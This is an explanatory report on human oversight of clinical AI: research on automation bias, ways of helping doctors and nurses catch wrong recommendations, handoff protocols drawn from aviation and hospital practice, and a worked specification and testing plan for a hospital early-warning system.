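The trial did not test the accuracy figure and the traffic light separately. The light probably had more effect, because only it distinguished good recommendations from bad ones. It was also a second opinion, so it could warn physicians about errors for which ChatGPT's own confidence estimate was high. But if all the models make the same mistake, the light will be green when it should be red. The trial's registered plan, in Veeva's *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, includes comparing the effect across confidence signals, which could show how much harm a false green light does.

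One of Buçinca and colleagues' designs told people when the AI was uncertain, but they did not do significantly better than people who got only the explanation. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, the AI's displayed confidence did not strongly predict whether people changed their answers. People may also misread probabilities. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) found that decisions improved when researchers adjusted calibrated scores for how people perceive probabilities.

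A display can raise people's trust in an AI without helping them catch its mistakes. In *Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis*, nine physicians reviewed an AI's outlines of diseased areas on spinal scans. Showing them where the AI was uncertain raised their trust from 3.2 to 3.8 out of 5 and cut the average review from 45 seconds to 39. These results could mean that the display directed physicians to the doubtful areas, or that it reassured them about outlines that were wrong.

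### Withholding advice

Selective advice can keep people from following a wrong recommendation by not showing it to them. The person makes every decision, but the system withholds its recommendation when the recommendation is likely to be wrong or when the person is likely to be right without it. Researchers have developed systems that learn when advice would improve a person's decision, and some adapt to the individual's strengths.

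People may stop listening to an AI that often withholds advice. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* with 455 people who made eight financial decisions. For one group, the AI withheld its advice on two of the first six decisions. The researchers then measured how often people switched to the AI's recommendation on the last two, when everyone got advice.

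| | AI always advised | AI sometimes withheld advice |
|---|---|---|
| People who rated themselves as most expert | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Everyone else | 73.4% | 68.1% |

The drop among the less expert people could have been due to chance. Among the self-rated experts, sometimes withholding advice seems to have prevented a decline in how often they accepted it when their first answer was wrong. Acceptance fell from 57% early on to 41% later among experts who always got advice, but rose from 61% to 67% among those who sometimes got none. The effect depended on how expert people thought they were, and their actual accuracy did not predict it.

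Wolczynski and colleagues argue that constant advice is tiring to evaluate. Experts reported less mental effort when the AI sometimes withheld advice, but the researchers estimate that this lower effort explains only about 2.3 points of the 15-point difference.

The experiment shows that experts won't necessarily ignore an AI that sometimes withholds advice, but it does not show that selective advice prevents errors, because all of the advice was correct and the AI withheld it at random. A real system would have to predict when its advice was wrong and, as with deferral, would miss the errors it made with high confidence. As with a critic, people might also take silence as a sign that nothing is wrong. If an AI that usually marks tumours leaves a scan unmarked because it is unsure, the screen should display that reason to the radiologist.

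The AI can also delay its advice or wait until someone asks for it. In Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, neither approach differed significantly from making people answer first. Pressing a button to see the advice takes less effort than giving a compulsory first answer, but busy people may learn to press it every time.

### Practice on the AI's errors

People could learn to spot a particular AI's errors by working through examples, at least in a simple task with immediate feedback. In *Learning to Trust* (2026), participants saw only an AI's confidence score, predicted whether its answer was right, and found out immediately. They steadily got better at this, whether the AI was overconfident or underconfident. They even learned to use scores where higher confidence meant lower accuracy.

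General training in AI is another measure, but physicians who had it still scored lower when the AI's advice contained errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that errors planted in half of the cases lowered their diagnostic scores by 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Their 20-hour course covered what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. Every participant had taken it, so the trial cannot show whether untrained physicians would have done worse. The 7.6-point gain from Qazi and colleagues' signals is about half the size of this loss, though the two trials used different physicians and versions of ChatGPT.

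Knowledge of the subject may protect people more than knowledge of AI. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, 20 radiology residents assessed breast images with AI risk estimates, some of them wrong. Advanced residents had about a tenth of the odds of agreeing with a wrong estimate that residents early in training had. The two groups differ in ways other than knowledge, but the result fits the finding that very experienced radiologists were the least swayed by wrong mammogram grades.

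Raising the stakes does not seem to replace practice. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), access to wrong AI advice lowered accuracy by about 18 percentage points without added stakes and about 16 points with them. That difference could easily be due to chance. People with access to the AI also admitted less often that they didn't know the answer.

A hospital could build practice cases from errors its own system has made and include enough correct recommendations that staff do not learn to reject everything. Staff would need new cases after each major update, because the new version may fail in different ways.

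### Monitoring across many cases

The measures described so far help one person judge one recommendation. They are poorly suited to showing that a system is getting worse, because one person sees too few errors to notice the change.

Suppose an AI's error rate doubles from 4% to 8%. A doctor who sees 50 of its recommendations a month would then get an average of four wrong ones instead of two. Even at the old rate, chance alone would produce four or more errors in about one month in seven, so the doctor has little reason to suspect a fault. A hospital group that receives 5,000 recommendations a month would get an average of 400 wrong ones instead of 200, an increase far larger than chance could explain.

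This calculation assumes that someone soon learns which recommendations were wrong. When that takes months, Schlicker and colleagues propose tracking changes in the mix of patients and in how common a condition appears to be. If an AI reports half as many heart murmurs as it did last month, something has probably changed, even if nobody yet knows which patients it misdiagnosed.

Disagreement between doctors and the AI is another possible signal. In the earlier heart-sound calculation, it rose from 22% of recordings to 44% as the AI's accuracy fell from 96% to 60%. But this works only if the hospital records the doctors' answers before they see the AI's, because doctors who adopt its errors no longer disagree with it. Cognitive forcing could therefore be useful for monitoring even where it does not improve individual decisions. To save time, a hospital could ask for first answers on only a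 random sample of cases.

Central monitoring cannot protect the patients whose cases reveal the fault, and it can miss a problem that affects only a small group. The figures may also change because of the patients rather than the AI, so someone with the authority to switch the system off has to investigate each alarm.

### Choosing between the measures

The right measure depends partly on which mistake people already make. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, dermatologists switched to the AI's correct advice in only 139 of the 1,384 cases where they were initially wrong. They gave up a correct answer for the AI's wrong one in 82 of 569 cases. Like the endoscopists, they would probably benefit more from help recognising good advice than from a warning to distrust the AI.

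The table ranks the measures by how well experiments show that they help people catch wrong recommendations. Central monitoring comes last because it is supported by an argument rather than a trial, but it is the only measure designed to detect a gradual decline.

| Measure | Evidence | Main cost or risk | Where it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Answering before seeing the AI | Moderate but mixed: it helped in the meal and trainee-teacher experiments, but not in the heart-sound trial | Extra time; people may reject some good advice | Infrequent, high-stakes decisions where people can investigate a disagreement |
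| 2. Warning signals from other AI models | Promising: one randomised trial with 72 physicians, combined with an accuracy figure | False reassurance when the models share an error | Advice from chatbots, whose own confidence may be unreliable |
| 3. Explanations and citations | Mixed: they can improve overall accuracy, but can also make wrong answers more convincing | Reading time; misplaced confidence | Tasks where checking an answer is much quicker than finding one |
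| 4. Practice on known errors | Weak: people learned in a simple laboratory task | Staff time; new cases after each update | Systems with stable, recognisable faults |
| 5. Selective advice | Weak: it kept self-rated experts receptive, but the experiment included no wrong advice | Loss of useful advice; people may misread silence | Experienced users who get many recommendations |
| 6. Central monitoring | Untested in these experiments, but supported by simple statistics | Needs prompt outcomes or recorded first answers | Any system that handles many cases, alongside the other measures |

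## How should a handoff be specified and tested before use?

The specification for a handoff should state who is in control at every moment, what information passes with control, and what happens if nobody takes control. Pilots and hospital doctors already have procedures for handing off to each other, and much of what they do also works with machines. Designers should then test people and AI together, and report results separately for cases where the AI is wrong.

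### How pilots exchange the controls

Training aircraft usually have two sets of controls, so each pilot can believe that the other is flying. In the FAA's *Positive Exchange of Flight Controls Program* (1995), the US aviation regulator attributes numerous accidents to such misunderstandings and recommends a spoken exchange in three steps:

1. The instructor says, "You have the flight controls."
2. The student replies, "I have the flight controls."
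3. The instructor repeats, "You have the flight controls."

The instructor should also check visually that the student has taken the controls. A student who is handing control back keeps flying until the instructor says "I have the flight controls", so that somebody is always flying. In an emergency, the instructor takes the controls, calmly announces it, and makes sure the student lets go. The regulator warns that anxious students can be very strong and that an instructor gains nothing by fighting one for control.

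AOPA, an American association of aircraft owners and pilots, describes an October 2014 landing accident in which a pilot and an instructor both saw that their Piper was too low. The instructor expected the pilot to add power and said nothing. The pilot did not react, and the aircraft hit a bank of earth short of the runway. They needed to agree on which of them would act, since another warning would have given them no new information.

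### How doctors hand over patients

I-PASS is a protocol for hospital shift changes, named after its five parts. Doctors use it in writing and in conversation. The right-hand column shows how much of each part a program like the Epic index could supply.

| Part of I-PASS | What the doctors do | What risk-scoring software could supply |
|---|---|---|
| Illness severity | Say how sick the patient is | A score and its recent trend |
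| Patient summary | Explain why the patient is in hospital and what has happened since | Recent measurements, but little of the story behind them |
| Action list | List what still needs doing | A deadline for seeing the patient |
| Situation awareness and contingency plans | Say what could go wrong and what to do if it does | Only plans that staff have already written |
| Synthesis by receiver | The incoming doctor sums up the case and asks questions | A form to fill in, with no judgement of whether the answer makes sense |

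*Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program* (2014) tested the I-PASS handoff programme with doctors in training at nine children's units in the United States and Canada. The study covered 10,740 admissions and compared six months before the programme with the same calendar months after it. Medical errors fell by 23%, from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions, and preventable harm to patients fell by 30%, from 4.7 to 3.3 events per 100 admissions. Handoffs took about as long as before, going from 2.4 to 2.5 minutes per patient.

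The study had no control group, but the result is more convincing because the doctors who classified each incident did not know whether it had happened before or after the change. Harm that better communication could not have prevented stayed about the same, which suggests that the researchers had not simply become worse at finding problems. However, errors fell significantly at only six of the nine hospitals. The programme also included workshops, role-play, observation by senior doctors and a publicity campaign, so nobody can tell how much of the gain came from the five-part format.

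Later evidence is mixed, and a complete handover does not guarantee a better outcome for the patient. Starmer, Spector and colleagues studied I-PASS in 32 hospitals, where the share of handovers in which the receiver summed up the case rose from 31% to 83%, and the harmful events that doctors attributed to handovers fell by 47%. The 47% figure comes from surveys of the doctors, which had a response rate of 58.6% according to ACP Hospitalist's *Resident handoff quality, adverse event rate improved after I-PASS implementation* (2022). *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention* (Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues, 2022) found that written handovers were still much better after 18 months, but readmissions had not changed significantly.

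### What carries over to machines

The rule that somebody is always flying also works well outside aviation. UN Regulation 157 requires automated cars to keep driving while they wait for the driver to respond. Software can also do the equivalent of the instructor's visual check, for example by detecting whether the driver's hands are on the wheel.

Machines are good at including every item in a handoff. *Addition of CORES to the I-PASS Handoff* cites a 2016 study by Clarke and colleagues in which a structured electronic form raised doctors' compliance with a handover format from 73% to 96%.

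Another aviation rule could help the person who receives control. According to the FAA's *Aviation Instructor's Handbook*, airline crews must avoid nonessential activities, such as chatting, during taxi, takeoff, landing and most flying below 10,000 feet. A hospital could hold back routine messages while a nurse takes over the care of a deteriorating patient.

The receiver's summary is the hardest part of a handoff between people to reproduce when one side is automated. A doctor who hears a colleague summarize a case incorrectly can correct the mistake, and one who hears hesitation can explain further. An "accept" button records only that someone pressed it, not whether they understood the handoff, and Claude Code's users accepted more than nine in ten permission prompts. A language model could compare a nurse's summary with the patient's record, but if the record is wrong, the model may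 make the same error as the risk score.

Doctors can also mention their doubts, such as an examination they had no time to do. Software can report a missing laboratory result, but not a problem it has no data about. In a car, there may also be too little time to give a message three times.

Emergency takeovers need a rule about who gives up control. On the 737 MAX, pilots pulled the nose up while the automated system MCAS repeatedly pushed it down, the kind of struggle for control that the FAA tells instructors to avoid. If a machine can take control without the operator's agreement, its designer must specify how the operator will know and how they can take control back.

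### Observability, predictability and directability

*Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2014) gives three requirements for people and robots that work together. Each must be able to see what matters about the other's status and knowledge (observability), rely on what the other will do next (predictability), and change what the other does (directability).

To specify observability, predictability and directability, the designer lists the steps of a task and asks who can do each one, how reliably, and who could help. One example is a robot that avoids obstacles but cannot always tell whether it could drive through one. A person can help only if they see a picture of the obstacle (observability), the robot always asks before going on (predictability), and the person's answer changes its route (directability).

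Johnson and colleagues used this method in a 2013 competition run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, in which teams remotely operated a simulated humanoid robot. One task was to pick up a hose. The team first recorded a successful grasp and replayed it automatically. This often failed, because the robot could not detect whether it had hold of the hose and the operator had no chance to check. Next they displayed each movement before the robot made it, but the operator still had to start again after a failure. Finally they let the operator change, repeat or skip any step.

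In the competition, the team used 50 of these recorded sequences in the hose task. Half ran without help. Eight failed, and the operator recovered each time. The operator could also move the robot's joints one at a time, which was slow. This method accounted for about 1% of arm commands, but three of the five hose runs would have failed without it, so rare use alone is not a good reason to remove a control.

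The team finished first of 26, with 52 points to the runner-up's 39. This result is encouraging but weak evidence for the method, because the teams also differed in skill and software.

The table gives one possible test of each requirement for a hospital early-warning system. *Human-Machine Teaming Systems Engineering Guide*, by McDermott, Dominguez and colleagues, contains a longer set of requirements that developers can adapt.

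| Requirement | Test | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Observability | Testers freeze a simulated patient's blood-pressure readings | The screen marks the score as out of date at the next update, and 18 of 20 nurses notice |
| Predictability | Testers ask nurses what the system will do if nobody accepts an alert within two minutes | 18 of 20 answer correctly, and the system does it every time in 50 trials |
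| Directability | A nurse asks for an alert if systolic blood pressure falls below 100, and testers then enter 98 | The alert arrives at the next update, even if the risk score is low |

These pass marks are minimums. If 18 of 20 nurses succeed, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 68% to 99%. Extra information on the screen doesn't always help, and Johnson and colleagues advise giving people only as much as they need to work together.

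### A specification for the hospital system

Suppose a hospital has 400 ward patients, and software recalculates each patient's risk every 15 minutes. Alerts go to a response nurse who is trained in critical care and has no ward patients of their own. *Examining the Role of AI in Changing the Role of Nurses* describes a similar team at Yale New Haven Hospital, whose nurses get alerts on their phones, look through the patient's record and examine the patient if needed. The numbers in this specification are illustrative, and a hospital would have to set its own.

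| Question | Specification |
|---|---|
| What triggers the handoff? | The score crosses the alert threshold, or rises another 10 points after an earlier alert. A ward nurse who is worried can also start it. If key measurements are missing, the system gives no score and asks the ward nurse to take them. |
| What does the response nurse see? | The patient's name and bed, the measurements that changed most and when staff took them, what is missing, and any agreed limits on treatment. The exact score appears after the nurse has rated their own concern from 0 to 10. |
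| How long does the nurse have? | Two minutes to accept and 15 more to reach the bedside. |
| How does the nurse confirm acceptance? | The nurse presses "I have this patient", and the ward's screen shows the nurse's name. On arrival, the nurse scans the patient's wristband. |
| What happens if nobody responds? | After two minutes, the alert goes to a second response nurse. After four, the system phones the nurse in charge of the ward and the doctor on call, and it keeps calling until someone accepts. |
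| How does control return to the system? | The response nurse records a plan and the conditions for another alert. The system displays them, and the response nurse and the ward nurse both confirm. Until then, the response nurse remains responsible. |
| What does the system log? | The time of each step and who took it, what was on the screen, the software version and threshold, the nurse's rating and action, how many other alerts were open, and the patient's condition over the next 24 hours. It also logs every deterioration that had no alert. |

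The extra trigger for a rise of 10 points avoids the gap in Duke's system, where a patient could get much worse during six hours without an alert. Hiding the exact score makes the nurse look at the measurements first, since in Morey's study the displayed prediction outweighed everything else on the screen. The nurse's first rating is only partly independent, because the nurse knows from the alert that the score is high, but it still helps the hospital monitor the software.

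Scanning the wristband serves the same purpose as the pilot's visual check. It shows that someone has reached the patient, which pressing a button on a phone does not.

The deadlines can add up to 34 minutes, even if the doctor on call answers immediately. A patient who gets worse just after an update may wait 15 minutes for the next one. If neither response nurse accepts, four more minutes pass before the system phones the doctor, who may then need 15 minutes to arrive. The delay can be much longer if nobody has measured the patient's pulse or blood pressure recently, because the score cannot reflect a change that nobody has recorded.

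Designers can easily forget to specify how control returns, because the software keeps calculating scores throughout. But if the response nurse leaves believing that the ward is watching the patient closely, and the ward believes that the response nurse is, then, as with the Piper, neither is doing so.

The software can also fail completely, so a separate device should check for a signal from it every minute and alert every ward if the signal stops. The fallback is for nurses to work out warning scores by hand, which they need to practise.

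#### Is the number of alerts manageable?

Even a good handoff specification won't work if nurses have no time to follow it. *The fifth vital sign?* (Romero-Brufau, Gaines and colleagues, 2019) reports 169 deteriorations and similar events over 31,159 patient-shifts (one patient in hospital for one shift). At that rate, 400 patients would have about 2.2 events per shift.

The table compares two thresholds. The sensitivity and false-alarm rates are assumptions, as are the 12-hour shift, the 30 minutes of work for each alert and the limit of one alert per patient per shift.

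| | Higher threshold | Lower threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Deteriorations that trigger an alert (sensitivity) | 55% | 80% |
| Other patients who trigger a false alarm | 2% | 8% |
| True alerts per shift | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| False alarms per shift | 8.0 | 31.8 |
| Share of alerts that are true | 13% | 5% |
| Nurse time needed per shift | 4.6 hours | 16.8 hours |

One response nurse could handle the alerts at the higher threshold, but the lower threshold would create 16.8 hours of work in a 12-hour shift. The lower threshold would catch about one more deterioration every two shifts, with about 45 extra alerts for each additional one caught. People also respond less carefully when most alerts are false. *Transforming clinical data into wisdom* describes nurses growing tired of alerts for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, in patients who clearly were not at risk.

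An average doesn't show busy periods. Even at the higher threshold, if alerts arrive at random, there is about a 32% chance that another will arrive while the nurse is still dealing with the last one. The second response nurse is therefore needed routinely, and the hospital has to staff the role.

The higher threshold would also miss about one deterioration per shift, so a ward nurse must be able to start the handoff. *Nurse worry as a trigger for rapid response team activation improving outcomes* found that patients were 57% less likely to go to intensive care when a nurse's worry was the only reason for calling the response team. The nurses may have called early enough to prevent a crisis, but these patients may also have been less sick to begin with.

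### Joint Activity Testing

These calculations do not show whether nurses will make good decisions once an alert arrives. Asking the nurses is not enough either, because people can misjudge how a tool affects their work. AI Frontiers cites a 2025 study by the evaluator METR in which software developers took 19% longer with the AI tools of the time but believed they had been 20% faster.

Joint Activity Testing, which Morey, Rayo and Woods began developing in 2020, measures how people and AI perform together as cases get harder. For the early-warning system, it would work like this:

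1. **Choose a measure.** One option is how much more concern nurses report for patients who later deteriorated than for those who did not.
2. **Choose the cases.** Testers take old cases with known outcomes and include some where the AI was strong, some where it was mediocre and some where it was poor.
3. **Test the intended users.** Nurses judge cases without AI and with each version of the design. Testers vary which cases come with AI, so that easy cases do not favour one version.
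4. **Plot the results.** A graph shows joint performance against the difficulty of the case. A sudden drop is a sign of what Ohio State University's *Joint Activity Testing (JAT)* calls brittleness.
5. **Keep the groups separate.** Testers compare nurses with and without AI on strong, mediocre and poor cases, and do not average the three.
6. **Change the design and test again.** The aim is to help nurses recognise and recover from any AI error, including kinds that the test did not contain.

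Deliberately including cases that the AI handles badly matters because they may be rare. If the AI does badly on 2% of patients, 1,000 ordinary cases would include only about 20 of them. Morey and colleagues also warn against simply patching each fault that a test finds. A patch may create new faults, and no test finds every fault.

They also argue that a hospital cannot avoid such tests by choosing experienced staff, because neither experience nor familiarity with AI reliably predicts who will recover from its mistakes. This overstates the evidence, since experience did partly protect radiologists from wrong mammogram grades, but the protection was only partial, so experience does not replace testing.

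Kulveit, Leech and colleagues argue in *Position* that AI evaluation in general should measure teams of people and AI, because tests of AI alone steer developers towards replacing people.

#### Costs and limits

Joint Activity Testing is slower and more expensive than running an algorithm on stored data, and it takes expertise to plan and analyse. According to Ohio State University, most of the laboratory's projects have had 20 to 30 participants. The nurse study had 462, partly because it was linked to a course. Small tests can detect a collapse in performance but not a modest decline. If 25 nurses each judge four poor cases and get half right, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points, and more if some nurses are consistently better than others.

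The test can also make people more alert than they would be at work. Nurses who see several bad predictions in an hour may start to doubt the system, which they might not do after months of seeing none. A test of single decisions also leaves out interruptions, so testers should send some alerts while the nurse is busy with another patient.

In *Joint Activity Testing (JAT)*, Morey and Rayo say they designed the method to help anticipate how a system will respond to untested situations. A hospital could check whether it does by holding back some cases, predicting their results from the graph and then running the cases.

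The hospital should start with cheaper tests, which would reveal many faults before it pays for a larger study. It can first run the software for a few weeks with nobody receiving its alerts, to measure the real alert load. Staff can then rehearse the handoff with simulated unanswered calls, frozen readings and a software crash.

### Two standards of success

The two standards that Schlicker and colleagues proposed, beating the AI alone and doing at least as well as the person alone, can give opposite verdicts. The table uses invented figures for the share of correct decisions:

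| Kind of case | Share of cases | Nurse alone | AI alone | Together | Beats the AI? | At least as good as the nurse? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI strong | 70% | 80% | 95% | 92% | No | Yes |
| AI mediocre | 20% | 80% | 75% | 82% | Yes | Yes |
| AI poor | 10% | 80% | 20% | 50% | Yes | No |
| All cases | 100% | 80% | 83.5% | 85.8% | Yes | Yes |

On average, this system meets both standards. But in cases where the AI performs poorly, nurses' accuracy falls from 80% to 50%. They still beat the AI easily, so a hospital that used only the first standard would count these cases as a success for human oversight.

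In 1,000 cases, the AI would help nurses get 88 more right where it is strong or mediocre and cause 30 more errors where it is poor. If an added error does more than about three times as much harm as an error prevented, the system does more harm than good. That could happen if the AI's worst cases were mostly missed emergencies.

The comparison with the unaided nurse matters more for the early-warning system, because the software cannot treat patients and the realistic alternative is a ward without the software.

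"Never worse than the unaided person" is too strict if it applies to every decision, because almost any system will sometimes lead someone to abandon a right answer. A hospital could instead require that nurses' accuracy be no more than five percentage points lower with the AI than without it on any kind of case. But if nurses are right 80% of the time either way, a test needs about 800 decisions with the AI and 800 without, for each kind of case, to have an 80% chance of confirming that the requirement is met. With 25 nurses, that is 64 decisions each on the poor cases alone. A hospital that cannot run a test this large can still rule out a collapse like the one in the table, and then use the log to watch for smaller losses.
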